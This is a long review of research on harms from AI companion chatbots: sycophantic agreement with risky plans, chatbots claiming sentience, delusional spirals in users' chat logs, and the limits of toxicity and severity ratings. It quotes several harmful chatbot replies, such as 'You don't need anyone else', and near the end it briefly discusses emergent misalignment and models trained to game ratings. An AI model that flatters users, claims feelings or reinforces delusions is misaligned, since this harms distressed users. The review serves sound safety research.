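*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used simulated users to avoid the problem of self-selected posts. A language model played nine characters who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or who belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist had reviewed the character descriptions. The characters talked to Replika in 25 risky scenarios, producing 1,674 exchanges. A second language model judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, and its judgments matched human ones in 86.8% of a sample of 250 exchanges. In the same test, the rate for Character.ai was 35.7%.

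Very little of this harm was hostile. Anger and annoyance were each the main emotion in fewer than 1% of Replika's replies, while about 91% of the replies supported or mirrored what the character had said. When a character announced a risky plan, 72% of the mirroring replies were harmful. One character felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised its support "no matter what". It told a depressed character who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else."

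The two studies' methods differ too much to show whether Replika has become less abusive. They do suggest that distressed users of companion apps are now more likely to be agreed with too much than to be insulted, though an insult may still do serious damage.

### What might make an insult hurt more

Researchers have studied depression, sensitivity to rejection and youth mainly in interactions between people, but at least some evidence on attachment to the chatbot comes from chatbot users.

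People with depression often think badly of themselves and dwell on criticism. If a chatbot calls such a person a failure, they may take it as confirmation rather than a malfunction. The evidence for these habits of thought comes from research that did not involve chatbots, and there appears to be no experiment on whether depression magnifies the effect of a chatbot's insult. Juneja and Lomidze's depressed characters were invented, so they can show what an app writes but not how much it would hurt a real person.

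Rejection sensitivity is a tendency to expect rejection, notice it quickly and react to it strongly. Psychologists have linked it to trouble in friendships and romantic relationships, but no one seems to have tested it directly with an insulting chatbot. If insults work like exclusion in the ball-tossing game Cyberball, where personality mostly affects how people recover, a sensitive person might feel no worse than anyone else a minute after an insult but much worse that evening.

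In some Cyberball experiments, exclusion by people lowered teenagers' mood more than adults'. It is unknown whether insults from chatbots also affect teenagers more, and researchers would struggle to justify exposing teenagers to an abusive chatbot. The question matters because many teenagers use these products. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a US survey in which 52% of teenagers regularly used AI for companionship.

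A chatbot's behavior probably affects users more when they are attached to it. When one Replika described having sex with others and said it was "worth it", its user felt betrayed and told the forum, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which people were greatly distressed by breakups with AI companions. These are user reports, not experiments, and none compares how attached and unattached users respond to the same insult.

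The people who become most attached to a chatbot may also be hurt most by its insults. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots particularly appeal to people with social anxiety or insecure attachment (lasting worry about closeness, or avoidance of it) because a chatbot poses no risk of rejection. An insult would then come from the one companion they had thought was safe. It is plausible but untested that this would hurt them more than other users.

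Researchers could learn more without abusing anyone by giving adults with different levels of low mood the same mild but unfair criticism from a language model, explaining the deception soon afterwards, and asking about their mood again the next day. They would have to leave out people in crisis, so they would still learn least about the users at greatest risk.

### Lawsuits and news reports

Some of the worst reported outcomes involve teenagers. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT sued OpenAI in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also mention a man who died by suicide in 2023 after a chatbot on the app Chai encouraged him to take his life.

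These cases mostly involve attachment and encouragement. Gemini's message telling a graduate student to die is a clearer example of hostility, but the reports do not show how it would have affected a student who was already suicidal.

Lawsuits contain allegations that a court may not have tested, and newspapers choose cases because they are shocking. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the person would have been harmed anyway.

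### Nineteen people's conversations

A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until it takes over the user's thinking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* provides the most detailed evidence. Its Stanford-led team obtained the chat logs of 19 people. Some responded to a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that sought people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. The team left out logs with no sign of delusion.

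The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. One user was sure they had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

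The team drew up 28 codes, or yes-or-no labels for things a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient. Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a yes.

The team checked 560 of these judgments by hand, and Gemini's answer matched that of the majority of human raters in 77.9% of them. Gemini tended to answer yes too often. Among 280 randomly chosen judgments, its answer was yes in 49, compared with 25 for the human majority. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high on average, although the error differs between codes.

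Chatbots claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented themselves as sentient in 18 of the 19 logs and in 21.2% of all their messages. One wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." All 19 users wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient. None of the 28 codes covers insults. The team developed the codes by reading the logs, so insults were probably not prominent in these conversations.

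After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times likelier to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages, and 7.4 times likelier to express romantic interest itself. The study's text describes these figures as likelihoods, but a figure caption calls them odds ratios, which would make the increases smaller than they sound. For example, if the chance of a sentience claim were normally 30%, the odds would be 30 to 70, and multiplying those odds by 3.9 would raise the chance to about 63%, roughly double.

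After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was also more than 50% longer on average, and after a romantic message from either side it was more than twice as long. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have drawn more of them from the chatbot.

### How a false belief can grow

Dohnány and colleagues compare these conversations to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. With a chatbot, it might go like this:

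1. The user drops a hint, for example by writing that it sometimes feels as if there is someone in there.
2. The chatbot turns the hint into a claim. Its training has rewarded agreeable replies, and it adapts to the tone of the conversation, so it may write that it has been waiting for someone to notice.
3. The user takes the claim as evidence. It sounds confident and seems to come from a knowledgeable companion, although it is largely the user's own idea handed back.
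4. The user replies with more conviction, perhaps asking what it is like to be trapped. The model now bases its next reply on that message and on its own earlier claim.
5. The chatbot goes further. The user spends more time with it and less with people who might question the belief.

People with psychosis may be more vulnerable at the third step because they tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. Isolation matters at the fifth step because a lonely person has fewer chances to hear another opinion. Dohnány and colleagues base these suggestions on research into psychiatric conditions, not on experiments with chatbots.

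In one simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows how the model adapts to paranoid messages, but not what a person would come to believe.

Even people who reason well may be drawn into delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot's sycophancy can mislead a user who updates their beliefs perfectly. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle illustrates part of the problem, because the agreeable chatbot picked examples to fit people's guesses.

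### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this loop in the same 19 people's logs. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did. The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message raised the odds of further ones, both from the other side and from the same side. In their model, this influence fades at a steady rate:

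influence left = starting strength × 0.5^(turns / half-life)

The half-life is the number of turns the influence takes to fall by half, counting only turns by the side being influenced. Strength is measured in log-odds, so a strength of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the researchers' estimates.

| Influence | Starting strength | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns |
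|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues emphasize that the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer, but both effects were close to zero after three turns. By then, the chatbot's effect on itself was more than five times as large. Delusional messages often came close together, so their effects accumulated. On average, the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was 1.09, enough to roughly triple the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

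If a chatbot's earlier replies keep a delusion going, starting a new conversation should help, provided the product doesn't carry over memory. But users can undo this benefit. One person in the logs asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots merely echoed their users. A version of their model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs much worse than the full version. A chatbot's delusional messages therefore help predict the user's later ones, which supports the idea of a loop. This does not prove that the loop exists, because something else could cause both sets of messages, such as a worsening manic episode or a return to a favorite subject.

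### Tests of newer models

Most of the 19 people had talked to GPT-4o, which has since been replaced. Researchers have used simulated users and real conversation histories to find out how other models respond.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 characters by combining details from 40 reported cases. Each character had matched 16-turn conversations with six models. In one version the character grew more distressed, and in the other the same distress came with a delusion, such as having a divine mission or believing that the AI was godlike. The study included 4,200 conversations, some of which tested possible remedies.

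With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a character's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models with publicly available weights did so in 53% to 61%. The weaker models were also less likely to suggest getting help when the character had a delusion. For example, when characters talked about harming themselves or others, OLMo 3 7B suggested help in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one.

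When the researchers asked these models to assess the user's distress, the models recognized it almost as often in messages with a delusion as in messages without one. Telling the models to assess distress before replying did not make them any less likely to confirm delusions. Telling them to check for a delusion and then plan a suitable response made them less likely to do so, but some models were bad at checking, and OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages.

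In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 people's logs. At each user message, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and judged its reply. The table shows how often models endorsed a delusion, claimed feelings or abilities they did not have, or wrote about AI awakening and similar themes.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behavior |
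|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original conversations are a poor baseline because Moore and colleagues selected them for their harmful replies. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies but did much better on a second attempt. The 50.3% from that attempt is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 did about 35 percentage points better.

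Newer models were sometimes worse, though. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a personal bond about twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason longer before answering made no clear difference.

When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that starts a fresh conversation and ends after a few exchanges is likely to miss this increase.

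The two studies tested different situations, which may be why they seem to disagree about how safe the best models are. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, a model that resisted the delusion at the start had its own sensible replies to build on. In *DelusionEval*, the model took over a conversation in which another chatbot had already agreed with everything. If a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones as strongly as Mehta and colleagues found, the second situation should be much harder. It also resembles a company replacing the model partway through a user's long conversation.

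### Differences between the app and the API

Most researchers test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send messages automatically. Ordinary users type into an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether this difference changes the results. The AI model Kimi K2 played users with conspiracy theories, mania or strange scientific ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. The researchers also ran the same 14 scenarios through the API.

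On the website, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on a measure of bad behavior that included flattery, escalation and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. GPT-4o suggested outside help mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on, when a user in trouble would be more likely to need it.

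GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, though by a smaller margin, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every model's API results to estimate what users see.

Results can also go out of date within weeks. In August 2025, an automated test of GPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much bad behavior as good. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, good behavior outweighed bad by a similar margin. GPT-4o's results barely changed, which suggests that OpenAI had altered GPT-5, not that the test had become easier.

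Each combination of model and interface was tested in only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately with each other. Still, the differences were large, which is a reason to treat any published score as describing one product on one date. None of these audits covers the newest models available at the end of 2026.

### Whether the chatbot caused the delusion

Everyone who contributed a log had come to harm or had a family member who thought they had. There was no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots claimed sentience to those users just as often, in 18 out of 19 cases, the claims could not explain why only some users became delusional.

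It is also hard to tell when a delusion began. The logs contain only the diagnoses and medical history that users mentioned, and often leave out some of a person's conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about hidden messages may already be ill. Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. In 1919, a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A chatbot could supply the theme of a delusion that would have developed without it, although unlike a radio, it replies to the person and can agree with them.

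The chatbot's agreement with the user may matter more than its claims about itself. In the logs, chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5% of messages, and claimed to be sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a new kind of physics. Someone can believe such a theory without believing that the chatbot is conscious, as long as the chatbot keeps agreeing.

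Aquilina and colleagues found further support for this view. A model that had accepted a delusional premise for several turns in a row was less likely to suggest getting help, and this acceptance distinguished the delusional conversations from the others. Expressing sympathy for the person's feelings was also associated with fewer suggestions of help, but the association was equally strong with or without a delusion.

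A chatbot sometimes can't agree with a user without making a grandiose statement about itself, as when the user believes it is a trapped god. Ordinary users didn't take more factual advice from ChatGPT when they thought it was conscious, but that finding may not apply to someone who thinks it has chosen them for a mission.

An experiment could separate the effect of agreement from that of claiming special insight by having a chatbot agree or disagree with a harmless false belief, with or without such a claim. Trying to induce actual delusions would be unethical, so the most direct evidence may never exist.

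### How common these harms are

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by early 2026. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These counts of known cases can't be turned into a rate, because many people never contact a support group or mention a chatbot to a psychiatrist, and some of those who do may have been ill already.

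In October 2025, OpenAI published the closest figure to a rate, estimating that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be around 560,000 people.

That figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped them, harmed them or made no difference. Automated detection is also unreliable for anything so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people.

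There is no comparable figure for insults. Zhang and colleagues' 2% is a share of the excerpts that users chose to post, and Juneja and Lomidze's tests used invented people in risky situations. A company could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of its conversations for abusive replies. Measuring how many users are harmed would take longer, because researchers would have to follow a large group of people and record their mental health before and after the abuse.

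## How much severity ratings of such outputs should count

Suppose a developer finds one vicious insult, thousands of condescending remarks and a few hundred claims to be conscious in a sample of its chatbot's conversations. It probably can't fix everything at once. Severity ratings, which are scores that a person or a model gives outputs for how bad they are, can help it decide what to fix first. They are quick to collect, but the rater usually knows nothing about the person who read the output.

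### How raters score an output

A rater works from a rubric, a written guide that describes each kind of bad output and each level of severity. The rater reads an output, sometimes with the messages before it, and picks a level. The developer then averages the scores or counts how many pass a threshold.

*BingoGuard* (2025) describes a safety rubric with four levels for each of 11 topics. For invasion of privacy, a reply that only discusses the subject is at level 1, general instructions are at level 2, detailed instructions at level 3 and ready-to-use instructions at level 4. The levels also depend on whether a reply would be harmful in any context or only in some. The privacy scale works because more usable instructions plausibly do more damage, but it could not grade "You're worthless", which contains no instructions.

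Kirgis and colleagues used a rubric closer to this report's subject when they tested ChatGPT on simulated users with delusions and conspiracy theories. Graders marked every instance of eight behaviors and rated its strength as 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (strong). Four were bad, such as sycophancy and delusion reinforcement, and four were good, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They added up the ratings and divided by the number of replies. A conversation of 20 replies with ten mild instances of flattery and two strong ones would score (10 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 20, or 0.8.

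This formula treats one strong instance as equal to three mild ones by convention, not because of a finding about users. The rubric also has no category for insults. If a chatbot told a deluded user that only an idiot would believe such a thing, a grader could count the reply as pushback (good), emotional escalation (bad), or both. The benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues adapted had a category for claims of consciousness, but they left it out.

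### Perspective's definition of toxicity

For most of the past decade, the standard automatic rater was Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives short texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw built it for comment sections, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used it to evaluate their models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Jigsaw plans to end the service on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

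Jigsaw trained Perspective to predict how human annotators would label a comment, not whether the comment actually drove anyone out of a discussion. Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment seems to include that effect, since it requires the comment to be both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the annotators' instructions let them label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

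Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They describe several faults that matter for chatbots:

- It scores a text without knowing who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before.
- It reads only the first 501 characters, so it would miss an insult at the end of a long reply.
- It systematically misses implied hate speech, which is a bad sign for detecting condescension, since that is mostly implied too.
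- In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.
- It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

A high score means that a text probably counts as toxic, not that it is very toxic, so a common swearword could outscore an original and much crueler remark. Users of the score also have to choose a cutoff. Two of the experiments described below used 0.70 and 0.33, so a post that scored 0.5 would have counted as toxic only in the second.

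Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labeled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models in a related benchmark also changed. A developer comparing this year's score with last year's might therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in its own model.

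The other tools developers can switch to have similar problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Some newer models are more flexible because the user can define harmful content in the prompt, but their ratings then depend on who wrote the prompt.

### Whether toxic text drives readers away

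Jigsaw's definition includes a prediction about behavior, which researchers have tested on social media. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) had 742 people install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments, as rated by Detoxify, from a randomly chosen group on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

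Users who saw less toxic text engaged less overall, by 0.054 standard deviations, and spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 fewer minutes a day. This is the opposite of what we would expect if toxic text drove people away. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There were also signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones. They may have been curious about something they did not enjoy, like the people who stayed to argue with a clingy companion chatbot.

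*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a larger trial on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors. The researchers hid posts with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more from 50,000 members and compared those members with 50,000 others. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Over 60 days, the filtering did not significantly change how often members visited, what they posted, or five of six measures of what they viewed.

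Perhaps Nextdoor had too little toxicity to matter. In an earlier trial there, members saw an average of only about two offensive comments in 30 days, out of more than 300.

Even more unexpectedly, hiding toxic posts worsened people's mood. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people for six weeks on Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid posts with a Perspective score above 0.33 from some of them. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in this group worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, while hiding a similar amount of random content had no such effect. The group whose toxic posts were hidden also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those who saw more posts from peers than from celebrities and organizations. The researchers suggest that hostile posts are often part of social life, so hiding them cuts people off from what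 their own circle is talking about.

The experiments show that a toxicity score can be a poor guide to what happens to readers, even for the one effect that its definition mentions. They do not mean that being insulted by a chatbot is good for anyone. People wrote the posts, and users often read such posts as bystanders, while a chatbot's insult is aimed at its only reader. Removing that insult also doesn't cut the reader off from a friend.

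Ratings also did not match effects in some cases with chatbots. For example, people found a companion chatbot's promise of "one more thing" manipulative but were no more inclined to quit the app.

### How far raters agree

If raters disagree about an output, its score depends partly on who rated it. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this with 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They asked 123 people in the United States to judge the last reply in every conversation, then dropped 19 who had been careless. The raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers counted the reply as unsafe in that rater's view.

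In-house safety experts judged the same replies and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the replies unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that ordinary readers missed, or their job may have made them too strict. It's impossible to tell which from the ratings, because nobody measured how the replies affected users.

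Most rating projects use only three to five raters per item, which adds an element of luck. Suppose that 40% of the population would call a certain reply unsafe. A panel of three random people would still have an unsafe majority about 35% of the time:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

With 104 raters, this would happen less than 2% of the time. But more raters can't remove real differences between groups. Aroyo and colleagues cite research in which Black and LGBTQ raters scored the toxicity of comments differently from other people. In their own data, which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure of agreement. Averaging everyone's ratings could hide that a remark seems harmless to most people but vicious to the group it is about.

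Model judges are cheaper than human raters, and their scores can agree with a person's more closely than two people's scores agree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade the same replies. The table shows the correlations between their scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Behavior | Two people | GPT-5 and each person |
|---|---|---|
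| Suggesting outside help | 0.68 | 0.75 and 0.69 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 0.37 | 0.56 and 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.21 | 0.38 and 0.42 |
| Harmful advice | 0.09 | 0.25 and 0.20 |
| All eight behaviors | 0.41 | 0.51 and 0.50 |

The two graders agreed well when the behavior was easy to recognize, as when ChatGPT gave the number of a crisis line. They showed almost no agreement on harmful advice, partly because one would label a passage harmful advice and the other would label it delusion reinforcement. GPT-5's higher correlations may reflect greater consistency rather than greater accuracy, since a consistent grader tends to correlate better with two inconsistent ones than they do with each other.

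The main comparisons between versions of ChatGPT were the same whoever graded the replies, because errors in rating single replies tend to cancel out over hundreds of replies. Ratings this noisy can show that one model flatters more than another, but they are much less reliable for judging how bad a particular reply is, which is what a developer has to judge after a screenshot goes viral.

Ratings from model judges can also be exaggerated. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots told to flatter users with chatbots told to challenge them. People who read the conversations rated the flattering chatbots as more sycophantic by 2.3 standard deviations in one study and 1.6 in another. In ratings by GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, the difference was 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, although these models rated a larger set of conversations than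 the people did.

People's and models' ratings differed most on excitement, one of the three parts of the scale. People rated the flattering chatbots only about half a standard deviation more excited, while the models rated them more than 3.5 standard deviations more excited. The models may have classified a chatbot as flattering and then rated it higher on every part of the scale. If they do the same with hostility, their scores could make a slightly curt chatbot look far worse than it seems to its users.

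### What people consider when they judge severity

Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, examined the reasoning behind severity judgments. They interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content moderation, law and mental health, and had them rank 20 kinds of social media content by severity. Participants distinguished physical, emotional, relational and financial harm, and most saw physical harm as potentially the worst. One expert put it above emotional harm because it was the "most measurable", so ratings may undervalue harms that are hard to measure. Another thought that people greatly underplay emotional harm.

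The researchers identified eight dimensions that make a harm more or less severe. Several of them depend on facts that the text alone does not reveal:

- **Perspective:** participants usually thought that the target of an attack suffers more than someone who sees it. When a user posts a screenshot of an insult, thousands of people see it, but only one was the target.
- **Agency:** harm seemed milder if the person had chosen to take part. This fits the difference between a roast that a user requested and an insult that arrived unasked.
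- **Vulnerability:** harm to children seemed worse than harm to adults.
- **Intent:** some participants excused well-meant content, especially when the harm was minor, but others thought that only the impact mattered. It is unclear what a chatbot's intent would even be.
- **Experience:** 22 participants said that events in their own lives had shaped their rankings, which helps explain why raters disagree.

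The other dimensions were scale, urgency and whether the harm was public or private. Participants disagreed about whether public or private harm was worse, and most chatbot insults are private. The study covered social media and did not test whether its dimensions predict actual harm. It does suggest that people rating a sentence without context must imagine a reader and a situation, and different raters may imagine different ones.

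### Expected harm

A developer that wants to reduce harm needs three quantities for each kind of output:

expected harm = number of cases × chance that a case does harm × size of that harm

The numbers in this table are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. They describe a million conversations.

| Output | Cases | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicious insult | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
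| Condescension | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Claim to be sentient | 500 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The sentience claims do the most total harm and the insult the least, though someone shocked by the wording would probably rank them the other way around. The insult is likely to hurt, but it happens only once. Condescension happens all the time, so its harm adds up even though it barely hurts anyone. Sentience claims are usually harmless, but they are assumed here to contribute occasionally to a disastrous delusion.

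A severity rating could at best estimate the size of the harm. A developer can count the cases in its own records, but the chance of harm depends on who is reading, and nobody has measured that chance for sentience claims. If it is 0.00001 instead of 0.01, the expected harm from sentience claims falls from 5,000 to 5, the same as for the single insult, and they move from the top of the list to the bottom.

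The formula at least shows how precise the missing number has to be. Sentience claims do more expected harm than condescension if their chance of doing harm is above 200 / (500 × 1,000), or one in 2,500. If a developer followed about 7,500 people who had received such a claim and none came to serious harm, it could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the chance was below that threshold. If some did come to harm, the developer would need a comparison group to estimate how many would have done so anyway. It can't estimate the chance from the logs of delusional conversations, because researchers sought out people who had already been harmed.

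Adding up harms in this way also assumes that many small harms can outweigh a large one. In the example, 2,000 people suffering 0.1 units each from condescension count as much as 20 people suffering 10 units each from a vicious insult. A developer who rejects this assumption could set a firm limit on the most serious harms and use the totals only to rank the rest.

### What an ugly output reveals about the model

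An output can matter even if it hurts nobody, because it may be a symptom of a faulty model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of models are faulty. A faulty model produces a hateful rant in 20% of tests, and a sound one does so in 1%. A developer runs one test and gets a rant. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is faulty:

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.17

Among 10,000 hypothetical models, 20 of the 100 faulty ones and 99 of the 9,900 sound ones produce a rant. Faulty models therefore produce 20 of the 119 rants, or about 17%.

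The model is probably still sound, but a 17% chance of a fault is a good reason to run more tests. If the next test also produces a rant, the chance rises to about 80%. If the next ten tests are clean instead, it falls to about 2%. These figures assume the tests are independent, so the developer should vary the prompts rather than repeat the one that produced the first rant.

An output's severity helps show that a model is faulty only if sound models rarely produce anything like it. If faulty models are condescending in 90% of tests and sound ones in 60%, a condescending reply raises a 1% chance of a fault to only 1.5%. When a user has asked for a roast, a vicious insult is almost no evidence of a fault, since a sound model would also comply. A calm but peculiar remark could be stronger evidence than either.

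A hostile output can be useful evidence of a wider fault even if it hurts nobody. In a case of emergent misalignment, a fine-tuned GPT-4o that made a remark about enslaving humans had also learned to write code with security flaws, which could harm people who never saw it say anything hostile. But researchers had created that fault on purpose, and we don't know how often an ugly output from a commercial chatbot reflects a wider fault.

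### Three views of what ratings are for

One argument for rating the text alone, as Perspective does, is that a developer can rate outputs before release, treat every model the same way and avoid guessing who will read them. But identical words can be a cruel attack on one person and a joke that another requested, so a text score will sometimes raise false alarms. These do little damage if the score is used only to pick out replies for a person to examine. However, nobody would examine a condescending reply that scores zero, so the developer would also have to check a random sample of low-scoring replies.

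Hartmann and colleagues argue that raters should consider context, and that whatever replaces Perspective should consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. They also want its score to reflect how much people agree. They concede that this would require collecting more personal data, often about the people a leak would hurt most. A chatbot developer would face the same problem if it tried to find out which users were depressed.

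A developer that rates outputs by likely harm also has a lot of freedom to choose convenient numbers, as the sentience example shows. But rating the text alone still relies on the rater's assumptions about the reader, which the rater never has to state. A developer could publish a range for each estimate and show whether its priorities change within that range. It could also make assumptions about a product's users as a group, such as that many companion app users are lonely, without investigating individuals.

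On the third view, a rating should reflect what the output reveals about the model. This works only while such outputs remain a symptom of a fault in the model. If a developer trains its model until the rants stop, the training may have fixed the fault or only stopped the rants. If it only stopped the rants, a faulty model will rant no more often than a sound one, and a test that finds no rants will no longer be evidence that the model is sound.

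The developer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and by looking for the cause of bad outputs before correcting them. For example, OpenAI researchers traced malicious answers to a "toxic persona" inside the model. Even so, this kind of test would miss a fault that never affects the model's tone.

Developers can use separate severity scores to decide what to investigate and what to fix first. A single vicious insult may deserve immediate investigation because it could point to something worse, yet still be a lower priority to fix than condescension. Using one score for both decisions would either exaggerate the insult's harm or delay the investigation.

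### The risk of rewarding flattery

Ratings can also change the model, because developers may train it to score well on them. Suppose raters score harshness from 0 to 10. "Your business plan will lose money" might get a 2, and "What a bold plan!" a 0. A model trained only to lower its score would learn to praise bad plans, which could harm the user more than an insult.

The danger is realistic because people don't always distinguish disagreement from hostility, as the experiments with disagreeable chatbots showed. Warmth and flattery are also hard to distinguish. Rehani and colleagues found that readers who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in two studies. They cite other work in which training language models to be warm made the models substantially more sycophantic.

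The obvious remedy is to penalize flattery as well, as Kirgis and colleagues did by counting sycophancy as bad and pushback as good. Developers might be able to use the scale by Rehani and colleagues to do this without making the chatbot cold. Readers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed servile, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34, but slightly more if it seemed excited to talk. A developer could therefore discourage servility and leave enthusiasm alone. However, these readers were judging someone else's conversation, and users may be less critical of flattery directed at them.

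The scale also doesn't account for whether the user is right. A chatbot gets a lower sycophancy score whenever it disagrees, even if it is rejecting a correct proof, so training on that score alone could teach it to disagree with users who are right.

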